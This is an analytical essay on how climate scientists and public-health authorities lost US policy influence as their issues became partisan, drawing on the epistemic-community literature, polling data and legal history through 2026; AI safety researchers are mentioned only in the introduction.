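# How climate scientists, public-health authorities and AI safety experts lost influence when their issues became partisan

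## What policy standing consists of and how an issue becomes partisan

Three groups of experts gained strong influence over US policy, then lost much of it at about the time their subjects became partisan disputes between Democrats and Republicans. Climate scientists lost influence from the 1990s onward, public-health authorities after the COVID-19 pandemic, and AI safety researchers, who work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, after the 2024 election. Scholars disagree about the cause. Party leaders may have turned their voters against the experts, the experts may have lost trust through their own conduct, or the public may have come to see them as belonging to one side. It is also unclear whether party politics explains the AI case at all.

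### The five parts of policy standing

Policy standing is the weight a government gives to an expert community. It has five parts: the community's access to decision makers, its legal mandate, its staff and money, officials' use of its findings, and the public's trust in it. These parts are worth examining separately because one can change without the others. Political scientists have no common vocabulary for them, and Christensen describes research on experts and policy as split among separate literatures, each with its own concepts.

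Experts can gain a formal mandate and very little else, as happened in European health policy. Health technology assessment (HTA) is the evaluation of drugs, scanners and other treatments, often to decide whether public budgets should cover them. HTA specialists had wanted a permanent network since the 1980s, and a 2011 EU directive established a "permanent HTA network". Löblová (2018) recounts in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* that the clause produced a formalistic grouping of officials from health ministries, while the specialists' own network continued to depend on one precariously funded project after another.

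Staff numbers can also grow without any growth in influence. In his introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) cited counts showing that the US federal government's scientific and technical personnel rose from 123,927 in 1954 to 238,041 in 1983. Yet the studies he reviewed found that scientists had only slight and passing effects on American policy over those decades. An office may likewise keep its staff through a change of government while no senior official reads its reports.

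Different people also control different parts of policy standing. A president decides who gets a meeting and who runs most agencies. Congress writes the statutes and appropriates the money. Nobody in government controls public trust directly, though politicians can influence it.

### Why governments listen to experts

Peter Haas's article is best known for its account of why experts have influence in the first place. His term for the relevant group is an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy makers need. The members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things:

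- principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem;
- criteria for judging whether a claim in their field is valid;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning practices they direct at the problem in the conviction that people will be better off.

By this definition, economists as a whole are a profession, but Keynesian economists pressing for a concrete programme can be an epistemic community. Haas argued that members of such a community, unlike interest groups, would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs.

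Experts begin to gain influence when policymakers are uncertain. A minister deciding on ozone policy in the 1980s could not work out the national interest from ordinary political experience. He needed someone to explain what was happening to the ozone layer, what would follow from acting or not acting, and who would gain or lose. That explanation shaped what the government thought it wanted. Experts who later took posts in ministries and regulatory agencies could make their influence last. Löblová divides the same process into three tasks, which are spreading the argument, gaining access and persuading policymakers. In Poland, specialists in health technology assessment ran workshops for ministry officials, some of the specialists gained influence inside the ministry, and they convinced the minister that their method addressed urgent problems he already had. Their Czech colleagues pursued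 the same goal but failed.

Several conditions make experts more likely to succeed. Haas stressed a crisis or shock, since officials seldom notice the limits of their own understanding until something goes wrong. He also stressed consensus, because politicians tend to settle an issue on political grounds when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) collected further conditions from two decades of case studies. Experts do better when they can reach all the top decision makers, when they shape the terms of a debate early, when the question is technical and rests on respected numbers, when rival networks are less cohesive, and when their goals fit existing beliefs within institutions.

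Most of these conditions weaken once an issue becomes partisan. Haas reported two views of why leaders defer to experts. One is that they seek information and follow whoever can credibly supply it, and the other is that they accept only advice that serves ends they already have. He tried to reconcile the two by observing that leaders may also defer when they do not know which course serves their own political interest. A settled party line removes that uncertainty. A senator who understands nothing about the atmosphere or a virus may still know which answer the party's voters and donors want.

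Some of the critics of Haas whom Cross surveys argue that experts can have influence only as part of a political coalition, and so bargain like everybody else. Cross holds that experts' policy goals must derive from their knowledge, because otherwise they lose authority with the officials they want to persuade. If both points are right, the allies who give experts access to officials also make them easier to dismiss when those allies lose an election.

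Experts can also lose influence for reasons that aren't partisan. In a case that Cross retells, trade specialists persuaded governments to include services in world trade negotiations, and their influence then waned because their work was done. A partisan reversal is the narrower case in which an expert community loses policy standing after a party that has come to oppose the community's advice takes power.

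### Polarization and sorting

Polarization is the growing distance between the two parties on an issue. It is called elite polarization when it occurs among officeholders, candidates and activists, and mass polarization when it occurs among voters. People often confuse both with sorting, in which views and party labels come to match more closely, which can happen without anyone changing their views.

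In *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, the political scientist Morris Fiorina distinguished the two ideas by starting with a hypothetical electorate of 300 people and changing it in two different ways.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives |
| After polarization alone | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives |
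| After sorting alone | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives |

Polarization alone would empty the middle but leave each party with a dissenting wing of 30 percent, while sorting alone would remove the dissenting wings without changing the country's overall mix of opinion. Fiorina argues that Congress has both polarized and sorted, while the American public has mostly sorted. His main example is abortion. Asked about six circumstances in which abortion might be legal, Americans on average accepted about four, and that average barely changed in four decades. Delegates to the two parties' conventions had begun to diverge before the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, but ordinary Democrats and Republicans did not separate in the expected direction until after 1992.

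*America's Polarized Public* (2013), a reply to Fiorina in The American Interest, called sorting and polarization two sides of one phenomenon and maintained that it reached the large majority of the public, not only activists. The dispute is less important for expert communities than it looks, because either process leaves a party with few members who will defend the experts.

Sorting mostly happens when people change their views to match their party, rather than their party to match their views. *The Partisan Sort* (Levendusky, 2009) traced sorting to the increasingly polarized terms in which leaders define their parties. Levendusky's *On-Line Appendix for The Partisan Sort* (2009) reports results from a survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly. Among those whose party and ideology came into line between 1994 and 1996, 75 percent had changed their ideological label, 9 percent had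 changed party, and 16 percent had changed both.

### Elite cues and counter-experts

Voters can adjust to their party only if they know where it stands. They can learn this from elite cues, which are signals from a party's leaders or media about what people on their side think. Levendusky found that between 1992 and 1994, 35 percent of the partisans who disagreed with their own party on government services and spending moved toward its position.

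Party cues do not always change people's views. Partisans who disagreed with their party on abortion most often changed neither their party nor their position. In 1972 the Democratic platform supported busing children to integrate schools, but 71 percent of Democrats in the survey chose the answer most opposed to it, and many stayed opposed. Levendusky's explanation is that both were emotional, personal issues on which people already had firm opinions. In 1992, fewer than 1 percent of respondents had no view on abortion, compared with 15 percent on government services and spending. If he is right, technical subjects should be unusually open to cues, at least until they affect people's daily lives, as school closures and vaccine requirements do. Few voters start with a firm opinion about climate models or the testing of AI systems. His surveys measured ideology and policy positions, though,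 so applying the result to trust in experts is an inference.

Party leaders who reject the main expert community rarely do without experts. They can instead appoint or cite counter-experts, credentialed people who dispute that community's views. Scholars have studied counter-experts outside US politics too. Cross, for example, lists Jeremy Youde's work on a "counter-epistemic community" in South African AIDS policy. Löblová's *Shadow expertise* examines alternative advisory groups that formed in the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic during COVID-19. Such groups don't necessarily serve a party, and they become a source of counter-experts only when politicians use them to replace the established advisers. Haas argues that visible disagreement among experts is often enough to return the decision to politicians, so counter-experts don't have to win the scientific argument.

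### Why the gap matters more than the average

Suppose two parties have equal numbers of voters, and 70 percent of each trust some expert community. Some years later, 80 percent of one party and 50 percent of the other trust it. The parties are now 30 points apart, but the national average has fallen only from 70 to 65 percent. A newspaper reporting that average could fairly say that trust had slipped a little.

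If trust had instead fallen to 65 percent in both parties, the average would be the same, but about two thirds of an incoming president's own party voters would trust the experts, whichever party won. With the uneven decline, the share is 80 or 50 percent, depending on the winner. A president whose supporters are evenly divided loses little by ignoring the experts, and may gain by attacking them if the distrustful half cares more about the subject.

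American institutions magnify the difference. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order on the first day in office, without a vote in Congress, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Changing a statute ordinarily requires the approval of both houses and the president's signature. An expert community whose standing depends on executive orders, appointments and invitations can therefore lose in a day what it spent years acquiring. A friendly government four years later does not make up the loss, because by then people have left and data series have stopped.

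The gap alone doesn't show how it arose. Suppose each party has 100 voters, 70 of whom trust the experts. If 15 distrustful voters leave the first party for the second and 15 trusting voters move the other way, trust becomes 85 percent in the first party and 55 percent in the second. The parties are again 30 points apart, though nobody has changed their mind about the experts. Only surveys that re-interview the same people can distinguish this kind of switching from persuasion. Levendusky's results make persuasion the more likely explanation in most cases, but they don't establish it for any particular case.

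The pattern also appears outside the United States. *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* (Post and Bienzeisler, 2024), a study with experiments in Germany, starts from the observation that people's trust in science is generally high but typically follows their political preferences once a policy dispute invokes the science. High general trust therefore does little to protect experts whose advice a party has come to dislike.

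### Three explanations and the order of events

The main explanations for these losses differ in who moved first, which means that dates can count as evidence.

According to one explanation, party leaders and the industries that stood to lose from the experts' advice turned voters against the experts. If so, the hostile speeches, the lobbying and the counter-experts should come before the fall in trust. Trust should fall mainly in one party, beginning with the voters who follow politics most closely, and the experts need not have done anything new. Fiorina's general finding that the political class sorts first and the public later fits this sequence, and his abortion example suggests that the delay can last nearly two decades.

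Others hold that the experts damaged themselves through error, overconfidence or dogmatism. *The Weaponization of Expertise* (Russell and Patterson, 2025) argues that experts' hubris during the COVID-19 pandemic undermined public faith in elite policymaking. On this account, trust drops soon after an identifiable failure, probably in both parties though not necessarily by the same amount, and politicians then exploit a distrust they did not create. Expert communities with no comparable failure should lose little trust.

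The remaining explanation is that experts became identified with one party, whatever the quality of their work. In an interview with The Signal (2024), the political scientist David Hopkins said that policy experts have gradually become more liberal and increasingly take the liberal side in public on contentious issues, including some outside their own fields. On this account, conservative distrust follows the experts' political shift and should spread across many fields at once, including those where nobody made a notable mistake. Party leaders attack the experts later, when their audience is already receptive.

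These steps are hard to date. Pollsters often start asking about an expert community only after it has become controversial, so there may be no earlier figures for comparison. Leaders can also act on resentment they sense among their voters before any survey detects it, which would make them look like its cause even though they were responding to it. The most telling evidence would be a fall in trust among one party's voters while its leaders were still on good terms with the experts, which would count heavily against the first explanation. A party-wide fall in trust with no preceding failure by the experts would count against the second.

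## Climate science in US policy, 1988 to 2026

### Shared concern, 1988 to 1992

Climate scientists entered national politics in the summer of 1988, and for about four years leaders of both parties treated them as advisers on a real problem. On June 23 James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent confident the recent warming was not chance variation. That August George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Later that year two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which recruits scientists from many countries to assess published research. The Reagan administration had favored an intergovernmental body. Member governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so they kept some control over what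 the experts announced.

The United States then made two legal commitments under Bush. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 required federal agencies to coordinate climate research and produce a national assessment at least every four years. In October 1992 the Senate consented without a roll call to ratifying the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which countries negotiated later climate agreements.

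Even when climate scientists were most welcome and had access, money and a mandate to study the problem, officials made little use of their findings. In 1989 the White House budget office altered Hansen's written testimony to make his conclusions sound less certain, and he told senators about the change. Bush's negotiators also kept binding emission limits out of the 1992 treaty. Congress has paid for climate research since the late 1970s but, as the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* notes, never directed agencies to issue rules cutting greenhouse gases.

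### The turn in Congress, 1995 to 2001

Members of Congress split by party before their voters did. *Climate-Change Views*, an article by Dunlap for the polling firm Gallup, describes a party gap in congressional votes on the environment that was modest from 1970 and became noticeable after Republicans won the House in 1994. In November 1995 a House science subcommittee chaired by Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, held a hearing on climate models. It was one of three hearings that autumn on whether agencies were basing environmental rules on unsound science; the others concerned the ozone layer and dioxin. Patrick Michaels, a climatologist who thought the models exaggerated future warming, testified alongside mainstream researchers. George Brown, the senior Democrat on the full committee, replied in a 1996 report that the hearings had produced no credible evidence of distorted science.

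Later that November, government delegates and scientists met in Madrid to settle the IPCC's second assessment. Its summary stated that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate", a stronger conclusion than the panel's in 1990. When the report appeared in 1996, a public fight broke out over the supporting chapter, whose lead author was Ben Santer of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that after the scientists had accepted the text, someone had changed or deleted passages expressing doubt. An industry group had already made much the same charge. Santer and his colleagues replied that they had revised the chapter in response to comments from reviewers and governments, as IPCC procedure required, and the panel's officers supported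 them.

The critics moved the argument from the evidence to the honesty of the people assessing it, without overturning the finding. A senator with no training in statistics could take a side on whether those people were honest.

In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. Both opponents and supporters of climate policy have since read a great deal into that number. The senators declared that the United States should not sign a climate agreement in either of two cases:

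- if it required emission limits from developed countries without also requiring commitments from developing countries in the same period;
- if it would seriously harm the US economy.

The resolution did not dispute the science or reject emission limits in principle, and it did not legally bind the president. Senators who wanted strong action, including John Kerry, voted for it. The vote therefore shows that both parties resisted one kind of treaty, but it is weak evidence of what senators thought of climate scientists.

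Negotiators finished such a treaty in Kyoto that December. The Kyoto Protocol required the United States to cut its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 7 percent below their 1990 level, and set no limits for China or India. Bill Clinton's government signed it in 1998, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate, where, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, ratification faced opposition.

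George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001 and dropped his own campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. He cited the exemption for developing countries, the cost, and the incomplete state of scientific knowledge. The White House then asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy replied in June that human activities were causing greenhouse gases to accumulate and raise temperatures. Bush acknowledged the report in a speech but did not change his policy.

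### Alternating governments, 2007 to 2024

The courts gave climate science its strongest legal footing. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, holding that the agency had not based that refusal on the science. In December 2009, under Barack Obama, EPA concluded in its endangerment finding that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that new motor vehicles contribute to the danger. The finding rested on the scientific literature, and under the Clean Air Act it required EPA to regulate those vehicles' emissions.

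Climate legislation failed in the same period. During the 2008 campaign, Obama and his Republican opponent, John McCain, held nearly identical positions on climate policy, according to The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax* (2016). Both backed cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell emission permits. A cap-and-trade bill passed the House 219 to 212 in June 2009, with eight Republicans in favor. Senate leaders gave up on it in July 2010 without a floor vote. Partisanship alone does not explain the defeat, because Democrats held a large Senate majority and several of them, from coal and manufacturing states, would not support the bill.

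Without a climate statute, policy depended on who was president. Barack Obama joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, which lets each country set its own emissions target, without asking for Senate approval. Donald Trump took the country out in November 2020, and Joe Biden signed an order to rejoin on his first day in office. In 2022 the Senate voted 51 to 50 to pass the Democrats' Inflation Reduction Act, which included roughly $370 billion for clean energy and climate measures. No Republican in either chamber voted for it. Three years later Republicans passed an almost equally partisan budget law that ended many of the act's tax credits early.

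Trump's first administration weakened emission rules and left the Paris Agreement, but it kept the endangerment finding and stayed in the IPCC and the 1992 UN climate convention. In 2018 it also published the fourth National Climate Assessment, which Trump said he did not believe. His second administration acted against the finding, the assessment, and US participation in the IPCC and the convention.

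### The National Climate Assessment and five chosen scientists

In April 2025 the White House dismissed the more than 400 scientists working on the sixth National Climate Assessment. Most were unpaid volunteers from universities and other institutions, so dismissing them saved little money. The government also lost the main group through which outside researchers contributed their conclusions to a federal report. The 1990 law still requires an assessment every four years. The fifth appeared in November 2023, so the sixth is due by late 2027.

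Energy Secretary Chris Wright meanwhile recruited five researchers to write a report. His department called them the Climate Working Group and asked them for "a critical assessment of the conventional narrative on climate change". The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026) describes the report as breaking with the broad scientific consensus and questioning the severity of warming. The members closely fit the definition of counter-experts. They included John Christy and Judith Curry, both atmospheric scientists with long publication records, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), Francis Menton, a commentator who supports the administration's climate policy, calls them some of the top people in the field. Their credentials are real, but the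 objection to the group was that one official had picked all five for their shared dissent and that they had worked in secret. They held at least 18 secret meetings, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*.

Two organizations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August 2025. They relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires advisory groups to hold open meetings, release their records and have a fairly balanced membership. The case went badly for the government:

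- In September 2025 Judge William Young, of the federal district court in Massachusetts, ruled that the law applied to the group, though he declined to issue an immediate injunction.
- The Justice Department then stopped contesting the claim that the government had violated transparency law, as E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reported, and in December Young ordered the Energy Department to hand over the records.
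- On January 30, 2026 he entered judgment that the department had broken the law's rules on openness and balance. He also dismissed EPA from the case, because, according to the Climate Litigation Database, he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had violated the act.

By then the group had disbanded. Young ruled on how the department had formed and run it, not on whether its report was right.

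EPA had cited the report when it proposed in the summer of 2025 to repeal the endangerment finding. One of its proposed grounds, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, was that the science had become too uncertain to support the finding. In a footnote to the final rule, EPA states that it "is not relying" on the report for any part of its decision. According to Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*, the agency also told reporters that it "did not engage at all" with the group of five scientists. That may be true of direct contact, but the proposal did use the group's work.

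### The repeal of the endangerment finding

EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin had called the endangerment finding the "holy grail of the climate change religion", according to E&E News' *EPA repeals endangerment finding*. The agency completed the repeal on February 12, 2026, and abolished every federal greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives mostly legal reasons. EPA now reads "air pollution" in the relevant part of the Clean Air Act as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, which excludes gases that act by warming the whole planet. It also argues that a question of this economic size belongs to Congress, which never clearly delegated it to the agency.

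EPA also argued that the standards were futile. It estimated that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from cars and trucks in the United States would lower global temperature in 2100 by about 0.037°C. Measured temperature varied by almost four times as much, 0.14°C, between 2016 and 2025. Because the standards would not have ended emissions entirely, EPA halved the estimate to about 0.019°C. For the purposes of the rule, the agency assumed that the climate models behind these estimates were valid, so its futility argument depends on mainstream climate science.

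EPA had anticipated this objection in its 2009 finding. It calculated that US motor vehicles produced 4.3 percent of the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions and conceded that it would usually expect a larger share before regulating a local pollutant. But it argued that a global problem made up of many small contributions can be solved only if each contributor does its part. Under EPA's new method, nearly any single source of emissions looks negligible. The disagreement is therefore about how the law should treat a small share of a very large harm, which more climate research cannot settle.

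Zeldin "continues to harbor concerns" about the 2009 analysis, according to the rule, but EPA chose not to issue a new finding on the science. This choice has a practical advantage for opponents of regulation, because a later administration could have used new evidence to reverse a finding that the science was too uncertain. If the courts accept the legal argument, the Harvard program points out, later administrations could not regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, whatever the evidence showed. Only Congress could restore that power, by passing a new law.

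The repeal took effect on April 20, 2026 and remains in force. Massachusetts, 24 other states and territories, and many local governments and private groups have asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike it down. On October 5, 2026, the court refused a group of young plaintiffs' request to suspend the repeal during the case. It also declined to pause the case while EPA considered requests to reconsider the repeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database's docket for *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. The court gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments, so it will not rule on the merits soon.

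EPA's separate findings for power plants and for oil and gas facilities were still in place in August 2026. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, reported that a repeal of the power plant rules had been under White House review since May. She attributed the delay to a case in which the Justice Department was about to join oil companies in asking the Supreme Court to block a lawsuit by Boulder, Colorado, partly on the ground that Congress had made EPA the nation's primary regulator of greenhouse gases. A rule denying EPA any such role would have been awkward to publish before the October 5 argument.

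### Withdrawal from the IPCC and the UN convention

On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to withdraw from 66 international organizations, including the IPCC and the 1992 convention. The order, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), lists the IPCC among bodies outside the United Nations, although two UN agencies founded it. No treaty governs IPCC membership, so a government leaves by no longer sending delegates, nominating authors or contributing money. But leaving the convention requires written notice and a year's wait. The United States gave notice on February 27, 2026, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives the departure date as February 27, 2027. As of December 2026, the country is still formally a party to the convention, which the Senate approved in 1992.

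The United States left the Paris Agreement for a second time on January 27, 2026. In practice, the withdrawal began earlier. Scientific American noted that the government sent no delegation to the UN climate talks in Brazil in late 2025.

### Party opinion since 1997

Gallup has asked Americans since 1997 whether the effects of global warming have already begun. Dunlap reported the early results by party, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* gives those from March 2026.

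| Share saying the effects have already begun | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46% | 47% | 1 |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

Republican voters changed their views later than their leaders did. In 2001, after the hearings, the quarrel over Santer's chapter and the Kyoto negotiations, about the same share of Republicans believed that warming had begun as in 1997. The share who blamed human activity was 52 percent in both 2001 and 2003, and fell to 42 percent by 2008. The steepest drop came over the next two years, 12 points on the question in the table. Those years included Obama's election, the cap-and-trade fight and the release of hacked emails from British climate researchers, so the timing alone does not show what caused the drop. Each party's share in a single poll can also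 be off by several points. Since 2010, Republicans' answers to this question have barely changed, and the gap between the parties has grown because Democrats became more convinced.

In both 2008 and 2026, 61 percent of Americans thought the effects of global warming had begun, but the gap between the parties grew by 19 points over that period.

Between 1997 and 2008, Republicans heard more about the scientific consensus on warming but became less inclined to accept it. The share who said that most scientists believed warming was occurring rose from 39 to 56 percent, while the share who believed it themselves fell. The share who thought news reports exaggerated the problem rose from 34 to 59 percent. It was 78 percent in 2025 and 71 percent in 2026, compared with 3 percent among Democrats.

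Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025), 52 percent of Republicans said there was solid evidence of rising temperatures, nearly twice the share who tell Gallup that the effects of warming have begun. Many seem to accept that temperatures are rising but not the conclusions that scientists draw from this. The parties are as divided over remedies as over effects. In a Pew poll from March 2026, 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

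### Climate science on the five parts of policy standing

| Part of standing | Strongest position | Position in late 2026 | Extent of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Leaders of both parties sought advice, 1988 to 1992 | The administration dismissed the assessment's authors and chose dissenters | Nearly complete in the executive branch |
| Legal mandate | The 1990 assessment law and the 2009 endangerment finding | The 1990 law stands; the vehicle finding is gone unless judges restore it | Large, and possibly permanent |
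| Staff and money | Steady federal research funding | Congress still pays for research | Partial |
| Use of findings | Emission standards for vehicles and power plants | No vehicle standards; power plant rules under threat | Severe |
| Public trust | No party gap in belief in 1997 | A gap of 54 points | Confined to one party |

Federal funding for climate science has held up best because Congress controls it. The administration's 2026 budget request would have closed the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs much of the government's climate monitoring and modeling, but Congress funded the office. Many Republican members who would never vote for a carbon limit have a reason to fund the research because there are laboratories in their states.

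The score for trust is the least certain because Gallup's questions measure beliefs about the climate, not trust in climate scientists. Someone can trust the scientists' temperature measurements but doubt their forecasts, or accept the forecasts but oppose the policies. Even so, only 6 percent of Republicans told Gallup in 2026 that they worry a great deal about warming, a new low for the party.

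## Public-health authority during and after COVID-19

### Standing before the pandemic

Unlike climate scientists, public-health officials could give people orders. Most of this power belonged to the states. State and local health officers could isolate the sick, quarantine people exposed to disease, and close schools and businesses, under laws that were often decades old. The Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* in 1905, and judges cited that decision for more than a century when they deferred to health officials.

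The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), an agency of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), had narrower powers. It could detain travelers who might carry certain diseases into the country or across state lines. Otherwise it mostly gave states money, data and advice, and its influence depended on whether doctors, hospitals and governors were willing to follow that advice.

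Before COVID-19, Democrats and Republicans differed little in their trust in medical scientists and their support for school vaccine requirements. In January 2019, the Pew Research Center found that 37 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in medical scientists to act in the public interest. The gap was wider for scientists in general, at 43 to 27 percent. That year, 86 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans supported requiring vaccination for children in public schools.

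### How a committee vote reaches insurers and schools

The CDC's most influential outside advisers sit on the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of independent experts that dates from 1964. Its working groups review studies of a vaccine's safety and effectiveness and draft a recommendation. The full committee votes on the draft in a public meeting, and the CDC director then decides whether to adopt it. Adopted recommendations make up the immunization schedule, which lists which vaccines people should get and at what age.

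The schedule looks like advice, but federal law attaches money and legal protection to it. Ruling on a lawsuit by the American Academy of Pediatrics, the federal judge Brian Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, listed the main connections:

- Private insurers must cover vaccines that ACIP recommends, at no cost to the patient.
- Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and the health system for veterans also tie benefits to ACIP's recommendations.
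- The Vaccines for Children program buys vaccines for children from poorer families from a list that ACIP draws up.
- The federal program that compensates people for vaccine injuries, and limits lawsuits against doctors and manufacturers, covers only vaccines that the CDC recommends for routine use in children or pregnant women.

Each state decides which vaccines children need to enroll in school, generally working from the federal schedule. A new ACIP recommendation almost automatically changes which vaccines insurers pay for, but it changes school rules only if a state acts or has already written the schedule into its law.

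When the CDC recommends a vaccine as routine, doctors give it unless there is a reason not to. Under "shared clinical decision-making", there is no default, and the doctor and family decide case by case. Before 2025, the CDC had used this category for only four vaccines, each time for particular age groups.

### Emergency orders in 2020

On January 31, 2020, Health Secretary Alex Azar declared a public health emergency, and President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13. California ordered its residents to stay at home on March 19. Within weeks more than 40 states had similar orders, many issued by Republican governors. Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, had been one of the first governors to announce statewide school closures.

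Trump's support for these measures was brief. On April 3 he announced the CDC's new advice to wear masks and added that he did not expect to follow it himself. On April 16 his administration published guidelines for reopening the country in phases. The next day he wrote "LIBERATE MICHIGAN!" on Twitter and posted similar messages about Minnesota and Virginia. All three states had Democratic governors and stay-at-home orders.

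A partisan gap in confidence had already begun to open because Democrats had become more confident. Between January 2019 and April 2020, the share of Democrats with a great deal of confidence in medical scientists rose from 37 to 53 percent, while the Republican share barely moved, from 32 to 31 percent.

Courts also began to limit health officials' powers. In May the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down a stay-at-home order that the state's top health official had issued without going through the legislature. In October the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the 1945 law behind many of Governor Gretchen Whitmer's orders violated the state constitution. The US Supreme Court had allowed California's limits on church attendance in May, but in November, after a new justice joined, it blocked New York's limits by five votes to four.

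Health officers faced threats, harassment and lawsuits. By December 2020, at least 181 state and local health leaders in 38 states had resigned, retired or lost their jobs, according to a count by the Associated Press and Kaiser Health News.

### The Great Barrington Declaration

Until the autumn of 2020, politicians who opposed the restrictions had few prominent scientists to cite. On October 4, three professors, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, published the Great Barrington Declaration. They proposed "focused protection", under which people at low risk would resume normal life and acquire immunity through infection, while society shielded the old and the sick. They argued that lockdowns were doing serious harm, especially to the poor, through missed medical care and lost schooling.

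Opponents replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum, which called the plan "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". Their main practical objection was that no country could isolate its vulnerable people while the virus spread freely among everyone else. Many older people live with younger relatives or depend on carers who would be catching the disease.

The three professors fit the definition of counter-experts, and Azar met them the day after they signed. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, called them "fringe epidemiologists" in a private email and asked for a swift published rebuttal. The established experts kept their positions in 2020, but later Bhattacharya became NIH director and Kulldorff briefly chaired ACIP.

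### Vaccine mandates and the Supreme Court

Vaccines developed under Trump became available in December 2020, but the Biden administration tried to require them. In September 2021 Biden announced that companies with at least 100 employees would have to make their workers get vaccinated or take a weekly test. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards, issued the rule in November. It covered about 84 million people.

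On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to block OSHA's rule in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*. The majority reasoned that Congress had authorized OSHA to regulate workplace dangers, and that for most workers COVID-19 was a general risk of daily life, like crime or air pollution. The three dissenters, all appointed by Democratic presidents, replied that the disease spread readily in shared indoor workplaces and that the majority was overriding experts on a question it did not understand. The same day, the court voted 5–4 to allow a vaccine requirement for staff at health facilities that receive federal money, because Congress had told HHS to set health and safety conditions for them.

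The justices decided both cases on what each statute authorized and did not rule on whether the vaccines worked. A few months earlier, the court had ended the CDC's nationwide ban on evictions on similar grounds. These rulings reduced what health agencies could do under broad, old statutes. They later constrained the agencies' critics too. When Murphy blocked the second Trump administration's changes to vaccine policy, he cited the eviction and workplace decisions for the principle that a worthy aim does not give an agency legal authority it lacks.

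### State laws limiting health officers' powers

State legislators made more lasting changes. By September 2021, Kaiser Health News had found at least 26 states with new laws that permanently weakened public-health authority. By March 2023, *The Washington Post* had counted at least 30, nearly all with Republican legislatures. The *Post* used laws compiled by several groups, including Temple University's Center for Public Health Law Research.

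In the 2021 survey, at least 16 states had passed laws limiting health officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation. At least 17 had banned COVID-19 vaccine mandates or proof-of-vaccination requirements, or made them easier to avoid. Other laws set a time limit on emergency orders or gave elected politicians a veto. Idaho, for example, let county commissioners overrule countywide health orders, and Pennsylvania's voters approved a constitutional amendment ending a governor's disaster declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.

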